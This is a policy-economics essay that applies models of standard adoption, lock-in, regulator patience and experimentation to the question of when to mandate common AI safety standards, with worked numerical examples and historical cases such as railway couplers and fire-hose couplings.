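Auriol and Benaïm argue in part that adopters know their own needs, while experts often misjudge a new technology. In 1877, for example, the American telegraph company Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. They also report that when the European Committee for Standardization tried to standardize new technologies early, its standards were generally obsolete before they were published.

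They also doubt officials' motives. By their count, over 700 organizations in the United States were promoting their own specifications as standards, and most attempts to assert authority came from industry representatives who wanted to hold back competitors. But these objections also apply under aversion, where a mandate could lock in a standard chosen by an ill-informed or captured regulator, so they weaken the recommendation to intervene as well as supporting the recommendation to wait.

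The recommendation to wait also goes further than the mathematics supports. Under tolerance, the market can standardize too little. In one of Auriol and Benaïm's examples, both standards offer the same benefit, Kx − x², where K is greater than 2, and the market always splits evenly. If K is 4, the split gives an average welfare of 1.31, while a mandate for either standard would give 1.50. The case counts as tolerance because each additional adopter adds less benefit than the last, but each still adds enough that a single standard is better on average. The split is better only when K is below 2.5.

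A market can also standardize too much. Suppose that a standard's benefits rise in a straight line until it has half the market and then level off, and that B is 40 per cent as good as A at every share. A will take the whole market and average welfare will be 0.25, although an even split would give 0.28. Large groups of adopters ignore the loss to a small group whose preferred standard disappears.

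Auriol and Benaïm acknowledge both failures but still prefer to leave the market alone when adopters tolerate incompatibility, because they expect regulators to do worse. That expectation is a judgement about governments, not a result of the model. A regulator with good evidence that it faced something like the first example could reasonably mandate a common standard despite adopters' tolerance.

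### Benefits that rise quickly and then level off

Many real benefits may not fit any of the three cases. *The functional form of network effects* examines a telephone network in which each subscriber wants to call only some of the others. The network's value to an individual subscriber is proportional to its size only under strong conditions. Under fairly general conditions, its value to a typical subscriber follows an S-shape, growing faster at first and then levelling off. Auriol and Benaïm treat telephones as their main example of neutrality, so this result undermines their classification.

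An S-shaped benefit can also produce an ending that neither aversion nor tolerance does, in which both standards survive if each has a minimum share. Suppose each standard offers a benefit of x² / (x² + 0.09), where x is its market share. If A has 10 per cent of the market, its benefit is 0.1 and B's is 0.9, so the next adopter has a 10 per cent chance of picking A, equal to A's share. Below that share, A dies out. Between 10 and 90 per cent, the market moves towards an even split. Average welfare is 0.55 at the even split and 0.46 if one standard takes everything.

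Shared auditors could easily produce this pattern. An audit firm won't train staff in a standard that only one client uses, so the next few clients make a large difference to whether audits are available at all. Once several audit firms offer them, another client adds little. If this is right, a regulator that wants to help a promising new standard should support it, perhaps by using it in public purchasing, until it has enough users to sustain its auditors, rather than mandate it for everyone.

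### Whether safety implies aversion

Auriol and Benaïm treat safety as a case of aversion to incompatibility. They claim that people show "little tolerance to incompatibility when their safety is at stake" and conclude that a threat to public safety calls for regulation or mandatory standardization. If this were true in general, every AI safety standard would be a candidate for a mandate.

Two of the paper's examples support the claim well. Keeping left and keeping right are equally safe rules, and the danger comes from drivers following different ones on the same road. During the great Baltimore fire of 1904 (which the paper misdates to 1842), fire crews came from the surrounding area to help but could not connect their hoses because their couplings didn't fit the local designs. Even an inferior coupling would have been better if all the crews had shared it.

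Other examples in the paper support minimum requirements rather than a single common standard. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, the liner *Californian* was only a few miles away but did not pick up its distress call. In 1914, an international conference decided that large ships should keep a radio watch 24 hours a day, a minimum duty meant to ensure that somebody was listening. Counterfeit medicines in developing countries are dangerous because their contents vary from one dealer to the next, and either of two different but competent sets of rules for making a drug could prevent that. Even the European Committee's later approach, which Auriol and Benaïm cite with approval, sets minimum levels of quality and safety instead of a complete design.

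Whether the benefit of a standard is convex depends on whether mixing standards causes harm, not on how high the stakes are. To check this, a regulator can imagine that every developer follows its chosen standard perfectly, and then ask what danger would remain that a common standard would remove. All of the danger would remain for hose couplings, but hardly any for medicines.

The AI standards most like hose couplings are protocols for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools and other services. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, lets agents communicate with one another. If such a protocol included a signal telling an agent to stop, an agent that followed a different protocol might receive the signal and continue, even if both protocols were sound.

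Bucknall and colleagues treat the benefit of adopting an agent protocol as proportional to the number of existing adopters, which is neutrality. They add that the benefit of a secure protocol can stay negligible until everyone else uses it too, which is extreme aversion. In Auriol and Benaïm's model, a regulator could leave developers to choose between two agent protocols of similar security, but an insecure protocol with a large installed base could prevent the adoption of a secure one indefinitely. Mixed use can also be dangerous, because systems that keep accepting an old, insecure version for compatibility can give attackers a way in. The operators of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, avoided a long period of mixed use by permanently disabling the network's old protocol on 1 January 1983, leaving only TCP/IP in operation.

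Emergency procedures may be similar. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Each company has its own triggers for stricter precautions: OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" levels, Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels. In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard classification of incidents, so nobody has to work out what a term means during a crisis. Mengesha warns that organizations that plan alone may produce incompatible protocols or leave serious gaps, even if each plan looks sensible by itself.

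This supports a common vocabulary for emergencies more than common triggers. AI incidents often cross categories, as when a cyberattack disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha notes that these fuzzy boundaries make it hard to repeat the standardization that worked for nuclear accidents. A classification mandated too soon could leave out the incidents that matter most.

Risk thresholds and safeguards are mostly matters of quality. If one developer protects its model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) under standard A and another does so equally well under standard B, neither makes the other's weights easier to steal. Trout argues that compulsion could raise frontier developers' profits as well as welfare by protecting their shared reputation. This is a strong reason to require adequate care from everyone, but any adequate standard would do.

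Mandating one standard reduces welfare most where adopters gain nothing from sharing it. Suppose that A is worth 1.2 and B is worth 1, whatever their shares. This lies outside Auriol and Benaïm's assumptions, but their formulas still apply. Each new adopter picks A with probability 1.2/2.2, so A's share settles at 54.5 per cent. Average welfare is then about 0.83, and a mandate for A would cut it to 0.60. If B protected the public too little, the regulator could require it to provide more protection, and developers whom B suited could still use it.

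Test methods fall between these cases. Having two sound methods in use isn't dangerous in itself, but the people who most need to compare results from the two may not be developers.

Auriol and Benaïm's measure of welfare, like Katz and Shapiro's, leaves out people outside the market. Developers might tolerate a mixture of incident-report formats while a safety agency fails to notice that two companies have reported the same fault in different terms. The market would then stay divided, and Auriol and Benaïm would advise leaving it alone. In the earlier tolerance example, the split was better than a mandate for A by only 0.03 per adopter, so a mandate would be better if the split did more harm than that to people outside the market. For reporting standards in particular, a regulator should therefore consider the public's aversion to incompatibility as well as the developers'.

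### Companies that wait for one another

Auriol and Benaïm's adopters don't look ahead, so they never wait in the hope that someone else will adopt first. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, study firms that do look ahead. In their model, an industry already uses an old standard, a new one becomes available, and each firm decides whether and when to switch.

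If the firms know one another's preferences and all of them would rather be on the new standard together, they all switch, even if the old standard has a head start. The last firm to decide would switch if the others had. The firm before it knows this and would also switch, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

Adoption can stall when each firm is unsure what the others want. A very keen firm will switch immediately and a very reluctant one never will, but those in between will switch only if another firm moves first. If every firm is in between, nobody moves, even if they would all prefer a joint switch to staying put. Some of these firms may not prefer a joint switch, and would follow others only to avoid being left alone on the old standard.

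Suppose two developers would each gain 1 if both switched to a new standard, and either would lose 2 by switching alone. Each thinks the other has a 60 per cent chance of following. Going first has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so both stay with the old standard. If each knew the other would follow, both would switch.

Firms may overcome this inertia by talking to one another, even if none of them makes a binding promise. Farrell and Saloner find that communication removes the inertia when the firms agree that the new standard is better, but can make it worse when they disagree. A firm that opposes the change but would have followed a determined rival can now announce its opposition and deter the rival from switching. A regulator who sees developers stuck on a poor standard should therefore find out whether they are waiting for one another or disagree about the alternative.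 If they are waiting for one another, a meeting may achieve what a mandate would, with much less burden.

AI developers have plausible reasons to wait. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists the burdens a laboratory would take on if it were the only one to adopt the paper's norms, including extra disclosure, documentation and adversarial checks of its claims. These burdens would produce the kind of waiting Farrell and Saloner describe only if the laboratory would keep to the norms once others had joined. A laboratory that preferred to free-ride would not adopt the norms even if it were assured that others would.

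Developers may wait for one another to slow down, as well as to adopt a standard. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem with two companies that continually choose a speed between pausing and racing. Once the more advanced company's technology is too advanced for safety research to handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum speed of development, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by slowing down alone. Each needs the other to slow down too, but they could do so while following different safety standards.

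Mengesha's proposal deals more directly with uncertainty about what others will do. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans, in a standard form, for what they would do if particular events occurred. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps, and a company that didn't follow its plan might forfeit a bond.

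Mengesha thinks that transparency alone, without a legal commitment to common responses, may improve coordination substantially. Farrell and Saloner's results support him where developers already want compatible responses but are unsure whether others do. But the results also suggest that a developer could use its filing to make clear that it would not change its own procedures, which would discourage others who would otherwise have moved first.

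## Choosing when to intervene

A regulator can use Auriol and Benaïm's model to predict whether a market will settle on one standard. On timing, they advise only that the regulator speed up agreement when adopters are averse to incompatibility, and otherwise let them experiment. But the regulator must also choose whether to act before anyone has adopted a standard, when one is slightly ahead, or when the contest is nearly over. The longer it waits, the more it knows about the candidates. Cabral and Kretschmer study this choice for a regulator who is sure that one of two standards is better but doesn't know which.

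### How a lead becomes permanent

Their model extends one by the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that random events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the result. The mechanism is clearest in an early version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

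Arthur imagines two equally large groups of adopters who arrive in random order. One group prefers technology A and the other prefers technology B. Each technology improves with use, so a group will abandon its favourite once the other technology is far enough ahead. Suppose A's supporters defect when B leads by 6 adoptions, and B's supporters defect when A leads by 4. The gap moves up and down at random until it reaches one of these limits, and from then on everyone chooses the leading technology. A wins with a probability of 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent. An observer who knew both groups' preferences could calculate those odds but couldn't predict the winner, which depends on the order in which adopters arrive.

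Cabral and Kretschmer give each adopter of standard i a payoff of vᵢ + w·nᵢ, which is the earlier payoff formula without the adoption cost or the market-size benefit. The term vᵢ is 1 for the standard the adopter prefers and 0 for the other. An adopter joins the standard it likes less when w times that standard's lead is greater than 1, so lock-in follows once the lead exceeds 1/w. That means a lead of more than 10 adoptions if w is 0.1, but only more than 2 if w is 0.5.

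In this model, the better standard is the one that most adopters would choose if nobody else's choice mattered. The chance that it wins without any intervention is:

1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴺ)

Suppose that 55 per cent of adopters prefer the better of two standards. If lock-in occurs once one standard leads by 10 adoptions, the better standard wins 88 per cent of the time, and the contest lasts about 76 adoptions on average. If a lead of two is enough, the better standard wins only 60 per cent of the time, and the contest lasts about four adoptions on average. Strong network effects reduce the lead needed for lock-in, so the market settles on a standard sooner but is more likely to settle on the worse one.

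These odds assume an endless supply of adopters. Arthur notes that when their number is limited, lock-in is no longer certain. In a market of six developers with w at 0.1, it cannot happen, because even if all six chose the same standard, a lead of six would be too small. With w at 0.5, it can happen after three adoptions. A regulator that doesn't know w therefore doesn't know whether it has years to decide or is already too late.

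### Number of adopters against share of adopters

The benefit of a standard depends on its number of adopters in Cabral and Kretschmer's model, and on its share of adopters in Auriol and Benaïm's. The difference matters much more in a large market. A lead of 10 means a split of 15 to 5 among 20 adopters, but 505 to 495 among 1,000. If the number of adopters matters and w is 0.1, the leader is about to take the whole market in both cases. If the share matters, a standard with 50.5 per cent of the market has almost no advantage.

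Suppose instead that a standard's network benefit is twice its share of adopters, so that it is worth 2 when everyone uses the standard and 1 when half do. A preference for one standard is still worth 1. An adopter will now abandon its preferred standard only if the other leads by more than 50 percentage points, which means a lead of more than 10 among 20 adopters and more than 500 among 1,000. If 55 per cent of adopters prefer the better standard and each follows its preference, that standard's lead will tend towards 10 percentage points. Both standards will then usually survive, provided that neither got far ahead at the start. Arthur similarly concludes, in more general terms, that lock-in may never happen if the lead it requires grows fast enough as the market grows.

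The effect of delay also depends on whether numbers of adopters or market shares matter. If numbers matter, closing a gap of six takes six adoptions whether the market has 20 adopters or 2,000. If shares matter, reducing a standard from 60 per cent of the market to 50 per cent takes 4 new adopters of its rival in a market of 20, and 400 in a market of 2,000. In that case, a regulator who waits while the market grows would need more adoptions to make the same correction, even if the shares had not changed.

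The value of an AI standard could depend on how many adopters it has or on their share of the market. Audit firms will find a standard worth learning if enough clients use it, whatever share those clients make up. A customer who wants to compare all the models on sale cares what share of them developers have tested by the same method. Among a fixed group of six developers, number and share rise and fall together, so the distinction matters little. It matters far more for agent protocols, which can gain adopters by the thousand. If each new server adds to a protocol's value, a lead could be decisive even when it is too small to notice as a percentage.

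### An impatient regulator

The regulator in Cabral and Kretschmer's model can only direct a certain number of the next adoptions to one standard, which it could do with a subsidy or its own purchases. In the mid-1970s, for example, the US Air Force ordered about 60 military versions of the DC-10 airliner, although Boeing had seemed certain to get the contract, and the order prolonged the DC-10 programme. A mandate is more drastic because it directs every remaining adoption.

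The best use of this tool depends on the regulator's patience, measured by the discount factor, which is the weight the regulator gives to the next period relative to the present one. It is close to 0 for a regulator who cares only about current adopters and close to 1 for one who cares mainly about future adopters.

An impatient regulator should support the leading standard at once if its lead is large enough, because an adopter ignores what its choice adds to other adopters' payoffs. This is the same externality as in the earlier example of a developer choosing between A and B. If w is 0.1 and A leads by six, an adopter who prefers B is 0.4 better off choosing it, but would add 0.6 more to the others' payoffs by joining A. On these figures, the regulator should support the leader once its lead passes five, which is half the lead needed for lock-in.

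An impatient regulator has no interest in which standard is better in the long run, so it gains nothing by waiting for more evidence.

### A patient regulator

A very patient regulator should instead support the standard that is behind. The best amount of support is half the lead, so if A leads B by six adoptions, the regulator should direct three adoptions to B.

Supporting the trailing standard, B, does little harm even if the leader is the better standard, which is likely. If 55 per cent of adopters prefer the better standard, a leader that is six ahead has a 77 per cent chance of being the better one. With N at 10, cutting that lead to three reduces a better leader's chance of winning from 98 to 94 per cent. If B is better, the same support raises its chance of winning from 56 to 77 per cent.

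Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas also show what happens when the regulator does too much. The figures below use the same assumptions and a lead of six.

| Regulator's action | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|
| Mandate the leader | 76.9% |
| Do nothing | 88.1% |
| Direct 3 adoptions to the laggard | 90.3% |
| Direct 6 adoptions to the laggard | 88.1% |
| Direct 9 adoptions to the laggard | 80.9% |

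Directing six adoptions to the laggard restores the tie and is no better than doing nothing. The market gets more time to compare the standards but loses all the information from the leader's early success, and the two effects cancel out. The best compromise is to direct adoptions equal to half the lead, whatever proportion of adopters prefers the better standard, as long as both standards looked equally promising at the start.

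A patient regulator that can intervene only once should wait until the market is about to lock in. In the example, it would wait for a lead of 10 and then direct five adoptions to the trailing standard, which raises the better standard's chance of winning to 93 per cent. The regulator learns about adopters' preferences from each adoption until lock-in, after which adopters choose the leader whatever they prefer and their choices provide no further information.

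That moment is hard to recognize. A regulator that intervenes when the lead has grown to 30 would have to direct 25 adoptions to the laggard to reach the position it could have reached earlier with five, and it would have learned nothing from the last 20. Similarly, Arthur argues that after lock-in a small subsidy to the laggard has no effect, while one large enough to work may drive out the leader. He therefore thinks a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset.

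The timing would be even harder to choose if developers looked ahead. The adopters in this model consider only the present, but Arthur found that expectations about later choices can strengthen lock-in. If developers believed that a regulator would eventually mandate the leading standard, they would have a reason to join it now, and the regulator would lose the information it was waiting for.

### Why the best policy may be none

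Cabral and Kretschmer treat both kinds of regulator as extremes and expect real ones to fall between them. The best policy is to help the leader at one extreme and the laggard at the other, so they argue that a regulator in between may do best to help neither. They think the case for inaction is stronger if the regulator is also unsure how large the benefits are, or if adopters have more than two sets of preferences.

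The argument is plausible but looser than the proofs for the extremes. If the best amount of support changes gradually as the regulator becomes more patient, it must pass through zero, but possibly at only one degree of patience. Inaction becomes the best policy for a wider range of regulators once intervention is itself expensive or risky. In the table, the best possible intervention at a lead of six adds only 2.2 percentage points to the better standard's chance of winning. The expense of running a subsidy, or a modest risk that officials would favour the wrong side, could easily outweigh that gain. Mandating the leader would reduce the better standard's chance by 11 points, so a patient regulator has much more to lose from a mandate than to gain from ideal support.

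The model is also biased towards waiting because it assumes a perfectly patient regulator, who ignores the people living with incompatible standards while the contest continues. In the earlier example of aversion, a market stuck near its tipping point was much worse off than one that had settled on the worse standard. A long contest is therefore a serious loss for anyone who gives the present some weight.

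A more serious problem for AI safety is that this model defines the better standard as the one more adopters prefer. Developers may prefer a standard because it is cheap or because their models pass it easily. A patient regulator who followed Cabral and Kretschmer's rule would then improve the chances of the more convenient standard. To learn which standard protects the public, the regulator would need evidence from audits and incidents, which need not arrive at the same rate as adoptions. If it had good evidence that the leading standard was unsafe, it should act at once, regardless of the size of the lead.

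### Standards with short lives

How patient a regulator should be depends on the technology as well as the regulator's temperament. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television in the 1950s, which was likely to serve viewers for decades, with digital audio tape, which faced rapid competition from other ways of recording sound. A regulator should have been patient about colour television because most of the people its standard would affect had not yet bought a set. There was less reason to be patient about digital audio tape, because most of the benefit of a good decision would go to existing users.

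A regulator's patience depends on how much it values future benefits and how likely a standard is to remain useful. Multiplying the two gives an effective discount factor. Suppose the regulator values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's. If a test of dangerous capabilities has an even chance of becoming useless each year, for instance because new models all pass it or all fail it, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. For an incident-report format with a 95 per cent chance of lasting another year, it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The regulator should therefore be much more patient about the format than about the test.

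When AI systems and tests are replaced within months, the better options under the model are therefore to quickly support a test that is well ahead or not to intervene. Supporting a rival test to find out which is better makes little sense if both will soon be obsolete. Choosing the wrong test also does less damage, because it will soon be replaced.

It is hard to legislate quickly enough for a short-lived test. A rule that took as long as the slowest American workplace safety rules could mandate a test that nobody had used for years. Officials could announce much sooner that they will accept results from the leading test. Where a mandate is necessary, a review date or an expiry clause would limit how long an obsolete test stayed in force.

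Even when tests change quickly, developers can be locked in for years to the organization that issues them. This could happen if one organization issued a new test every six months and auditors' software worked only with that organization's tests. Company policies can also combine short-lived and lasting parts. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework 16 months after releasing the previous version, but it has kept the practice of sorting capabilities into levels. A regulator deciding how long to wait should consider the lifespan of whatever developers would find expensive to replace, which may be the file format or the testing organization.

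### How a common standard affects research

Another possible advantage of waiting is that companies may work harder to improve standards they don't share. Cabral and Salant (2009) develop this argument in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, a draft of an article published in 2014. Like Cabral and Kretschmer, they took their main example from mobile telephony.

In Cabral and Salant's model, two companies start with a basic technology and do research to develop a better one. In each period, they decide whether to agree on a common standard, choose how much research to do, and collect their profits. An agreement is permanent and gives both companies every improvement either makes. Cabral and Salant deliberately chose assumptions that favor standardization. At every stage, the companies' combined profits are higher with a common standard, and negotiating one costs nothing. Even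 so, the companies may prefer to keep separate standards until one of them develops the better technology.

To see why, let V_S(1) be the value of each company when they share a standard and have the better technology, and V_S(0) its value when they share a standard and have the basic one. Let V_D(1,0) be the value of a company that has reached the better technology on its own standard while its rival has not, and V_D(0,1) the value of that rival. If d is the discount factor and r is the rival's chance of success, the marginal return to research, before its cost, is:

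Common standard: d(1 − r) × [V_S(1) − V_S(0)]

Separate standards: d(1 − r) × [V_D(1,0) − V_S(0)] + d·r × [V_S(1) − V_D(0,1)]

The formula for separate standards describes companies that postpone agreement by one period. It includes V_S(0) because, if neither company succeeds, they adopt a common standard with the basic technology.

Suppose d is 0.9, r is 0.5, V_S(1) is 10, V_S(0) is 6, V_D(1,0) is 12 and V_D(0,1) is 8. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not a solution of the full model. Under a common standard, the return is 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 1.8. Under separate standards, it is 0.9 × 0.5 × (12 − 6) + 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 2.7 + 0.9 = 3.6, twice as much.

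Part of the difference comes from cases where the rival's research fails. A successful company that owns its standard can negotiate a better deal when the two eventually agree on a common one, so it ends up with 12 instead of 10. The rest comes from cases where the rival succeeds. Under a common standard, a company whose research failed still receives 10, because it shares the rival's improvement. With its own standard it receives only 8, so it has a reason to keep up.

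More research isn't always better for the companies, because one company's gain is partly the other's loss. Cabral and Salant prove that the companies will keep separate standards at first if the immediate loss from incompatibility is small and the leader's profits are not much higher than the laggard's. Once one has succeeded, they adopt a common standard. Keeping separate standards at first is also best for society if incompatibility adds little to the prices consumers pay. A mandate can be better if having several standards harms consumers greatly and companies' profits don't reflect that harm. Cabral and Salant consider the effect on research more certain than the effect on consumers.

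### Whether safety research earns a private lead

The argument applies to AI safety only if a developer with a better safety method gains something that its rivals don't. Safety research is often easy to copy once published, and a developer may publish it so that others will use it. If both companies benefited equally from any discovery even when they followed different standards, V_D(1,0) and V_D(0,1) would both be 10, and the return under separate standards would be 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0, or 1.8, the same as under a common standard. A mandate would then not weaken research, because the incentive that Cabral and Salant want to preserve would not exist.

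Some safety work gives a developer an advantage over its competitors. A developer that matched the protection of OpenAI's new monitoring with a quarter of the computing overhead would have a real cost advantage. A record of reliable behaviour may also win business customers. But a common standard need not remove these advantages. If it specifies the level of protection and leaves the method open, the developer with the cheaper method can keep it secret and still comply. The assumption that companies on the same standard share their improvements is much more plausible for a standard that prescribes particular safeguards than for one that sets a threshold or a report format.

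Common tests are a harder case. If all developers must use the same test, a company that improves it has to share the improvement with its competitors, so each may leave the work to the others. But if developers can use different tests, a company might profit most from one that its own models pass easily. Competition would then produce plenty of research into tests without making them better at detecting danger. Public funding for test development would address the free-riding without relying on competition.

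The model also assumes that the better technology is more profitable. Many safety improvements make a product slower or more expensive to run, or make it refuse requests that customers would pay for. If, under a common standard, the improved technology were worth only 5 to each company in the example and the basic one were still worth 6, neither company would research the improvement. Separate standards would help only if customers rewarded the safer company. For most safety research, Cabral and Salant's argument is therefore a reason to avoid prescribing methods too early, but only a weak reason to avoid common thresholds or formats.

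### Trying out alternatives first

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994), the discussion-paper version of an article published in 1996, makes a case for delay that doesn't depend on a private lead. In Choi's model, companies that try different technologies find out how good each one is, but they gain no competitive advantage because everyone can use the results. Choi says that this suits research whose results are public, such as university or government-funded projects. A good deal of safety research fits that description.

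The model has two users, two technologies and two periods. Nobody knows a technology's value until someone has used it. The users can agree on one technology and be compatible from the start, but they risk choosing the worse one. Or they can each try a different technology, give up compatibility for one period, and perhaps settle on the better one afterwards. A user who changes technology in the second period incurs a switching cost.

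Suppose each technology turns out to be worth either 10 or 0 per period, with equal and independent chances. Compatibility adds 0.5 per period, switching costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the users choose one technology immediately, each can expect 5.5 per period, or 5.5 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 10.45 in total. If they try both, each expects 5 in the first period. In the second, there are four equally likely outcomes:

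- Both technologies are good, nobody switches, and the user gets 10.
- Both are bad, and the user gets 0.
- Only the user's own technology is good, the other user switches to it, and the user gets 10.5.
- Only the other technology is good, the user switches, and it gets 10.5 − 5 = 5.5.

The average is 6.5, so the total is 5 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 10.85, and trying both is better by 0.4. If compatibility were worth 1 instead of 0.5, immediate agreement would be better by about 0.3.

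Trying alternatives is also less attractive if the future counts for less. With compatibility worth 0.5, the two approaches break even at a discount factor of 0.5. Trying alternatives would therefore be worthwhile for the more durable report format, with a discount factor of 0.90, but not quite for the short-lived test described earlier, at 0.48. These figures depend on the invented payoffs, but they illustrate how rapid obsolescence can make an experiment not worth running.

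Choi finds that experiments are worth more when the alternatives are risky and unlike each other. Two capability tests that draw on similar questions will probably succeed or fail together, so running both reveals little. A regulator could learn more by comparing an automated test with a long investigation by human experts, because one may find dangers that the other misses.

Users left to themselves tend to standardize too early. This is because, in the second period, a user deciding whether to switch considers its own gain but not the compatibility benefit to the other user. Suppose that the other technology has proved better by 3.5, compatibility is worth 1 to each user, and switching costs 5. A user would lose 0.5 by switching, so it doesn't, even though the other user would gain 1 and the two together would be 0.5 better off. Users can foresee that experimenting may leave them stuck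 on different technologies, so they agree on a standard before they know enough to choose well.

A regulator could correct this by promising to help developers converge after a trial. It might let them use different test methods for two years, compare the results, and then either mandate the better method or pay part of the cost of switching to it. The promise would also make developers more willing to take part in the trial, because they would worry less about investing in a method that few others end up using. Here a late mandate has an advantage over both an early mandate and no mandate. The regulator would have to allow for the possibility that the methods prove equally good, in which case the cost of switching could exceed the benefit of having only one.

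The weakest assumption for AI is that one trial reveals a technology's true value. Choi acknowledges that real experiments may give only imperfect evidence, which raises the question of when to stop experimenting. A two-year trial could show whether a report format is usable or whether a test gives consistent scores. It would provide much less evidence about protection against rare disasters. If one standard left a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster and another left a 2 per cent chance, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90 per cent under the first and 82 per cent under the second. Even a decade of experience would probably not show which standard was safer, so a regulator who waited for accidents to settle the question could wait far too long.

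Choi also warns against judging these decisions by their results. When a market standardizes early, nobody learns how good the rejected alternative would have been, so the choice is hard to criticize. When users first try several alternatives and these prove equally good, the experiment looks wasteful, although it may have been the right decision given what people knew at the time. He suggests this may be why people usually associate standardization with success.

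## What past mandates and refusals to mandate show

The models give regulators reasons to mandate a common standard early, late or never, and history has examples of all three. European governments backed one digital mobile telephone standard while the technology was still in development. The US Congress required automatic couplers on railway cars almost 20 years after Eli Janney patented the design that became standard. American cities still choose their own fire hydrants. Dial-up internet companies and nuclear operators reached common standards without a mandate. Nobody can observe what the rejected policy would have done in any of these cases, so the cases are more useful for finding gaps in a model than for proving it right.

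### Railway couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, a worker usually joined two American freight cars by standing between them and fitting an iron link and pin as the cars met. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured at work and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44 per cent of casualties.

By the 1870s, inventors had patented hundreds of alternatives. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers suggests that having so many may have delayed a solution, because a sensible manager would wait for a clear winner before spending heavily on what might be the wrong design.

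A coupler's value depended on other railways' choices only if cars left their owner's lines. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports that the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested Janney's coupler in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but kept links and pins on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, made the same choice in 1876. Passenger cars rarely moved between railways, while freight cars constantly did and had to couple with whatever cars they met. Refitting thousands of freight cars would also have cost far more, but the contrast is still good evidence that a railway gained much more from the new coupler if other railways adopted it too.

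Several states required safety couplers before the industry had settled on a design. According to Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*, New York, Massachusetts and Michigan had such laws while the Master Car Builders' Association was still advising railways to wait for a better coupler. McChord's *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913) argues that state laws made matters worse, because railways adopted different couplers for different states and then exchanged the cars. McChord sat on the federal commission that enforced the later national law, so he had some reason to disparage the states. But his explanation is plausible, because a minimum requirement doesn't remove a danger that comes from mixing standards, and separate requirements in several states can increase it.

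The Association chose the Janney type in 1888. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*, it first compared many designs and obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights. By 1893, on McChord's figures, about 23 per cent of the country's railway vehicles (0.3 million of 1.3 million) had automatic couplers.

In March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. It required cars in interstate traffic to have couplers that locked automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The Act did not specify a design, since the industry had already chosen one. It also required a single height for drawbars, the bars that hold the couplers, but let the railways' association set it. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) would choose the height only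 if the association failed to.

For brakes, the Act relied partly on pressure from other railways. A company that had fitted train brakes to enough of its own cars could refuse cars that lacked compatible brakes, so each railway that complied made it harder for the rest not to. The legal duty was too vague to enforce, because it required brakes only on a "sufficient" number of cars in each train. In 1903 Congress set a minimum of 50 per cent, which the ICC raised to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

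The deadline for couplers and brakes was January 1898, but the ICC extended it to August 1900. The rates below are McDonald's figures for coupling casualties divided by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
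| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908, the death rate fell by 59 per cent and the injury rate by 77 per cent. The law cannot explain all of this, because more than half of the fall in the death rate came in the first year, long before the deadline, when a depression had also reduced the number of trainmen by 11 per cent. The injury rate is better evidence of the law's effect, because it fell by almost two-thirds between 1897 and 1902, as the extended deadline approached and passed. Deaths then rose again for a time, and McDonald cites a trade journal's suggestion that better reporting hid some of the improvement.

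McChord counts all railway employees instead of only trainmen. On his figures, coupling casualties per million vehicles fell by 85 per cent between 1893 and 1911, by which time every vehicle had automatic couplers. The average train carried twice as much freight in 1911 as in 1893, so the work had probably not become safer for other reasons.

Neither set of figures shows how many railways would have converted without a law. Even if every automatic coupler in use in 1893 had been fitted since the Association's decision in 1888, railways were converting less than 5 per cent of the fleet a year. At that pace they would have finished around 1910, a decade later than under the Act. But they might well have converted faster as more of the cars they exchanged had the new coupler.

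### Fire hoses after the Baltimore fire

Some visiting crews couldn't connect their hoses at the Baltimore fire, which began on 7 February 1904. Seck and Evans report in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (2004) that the fire burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. A government study in 1904 found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling around the country. Manufacturers had patented their own designs, which protected them from competition.

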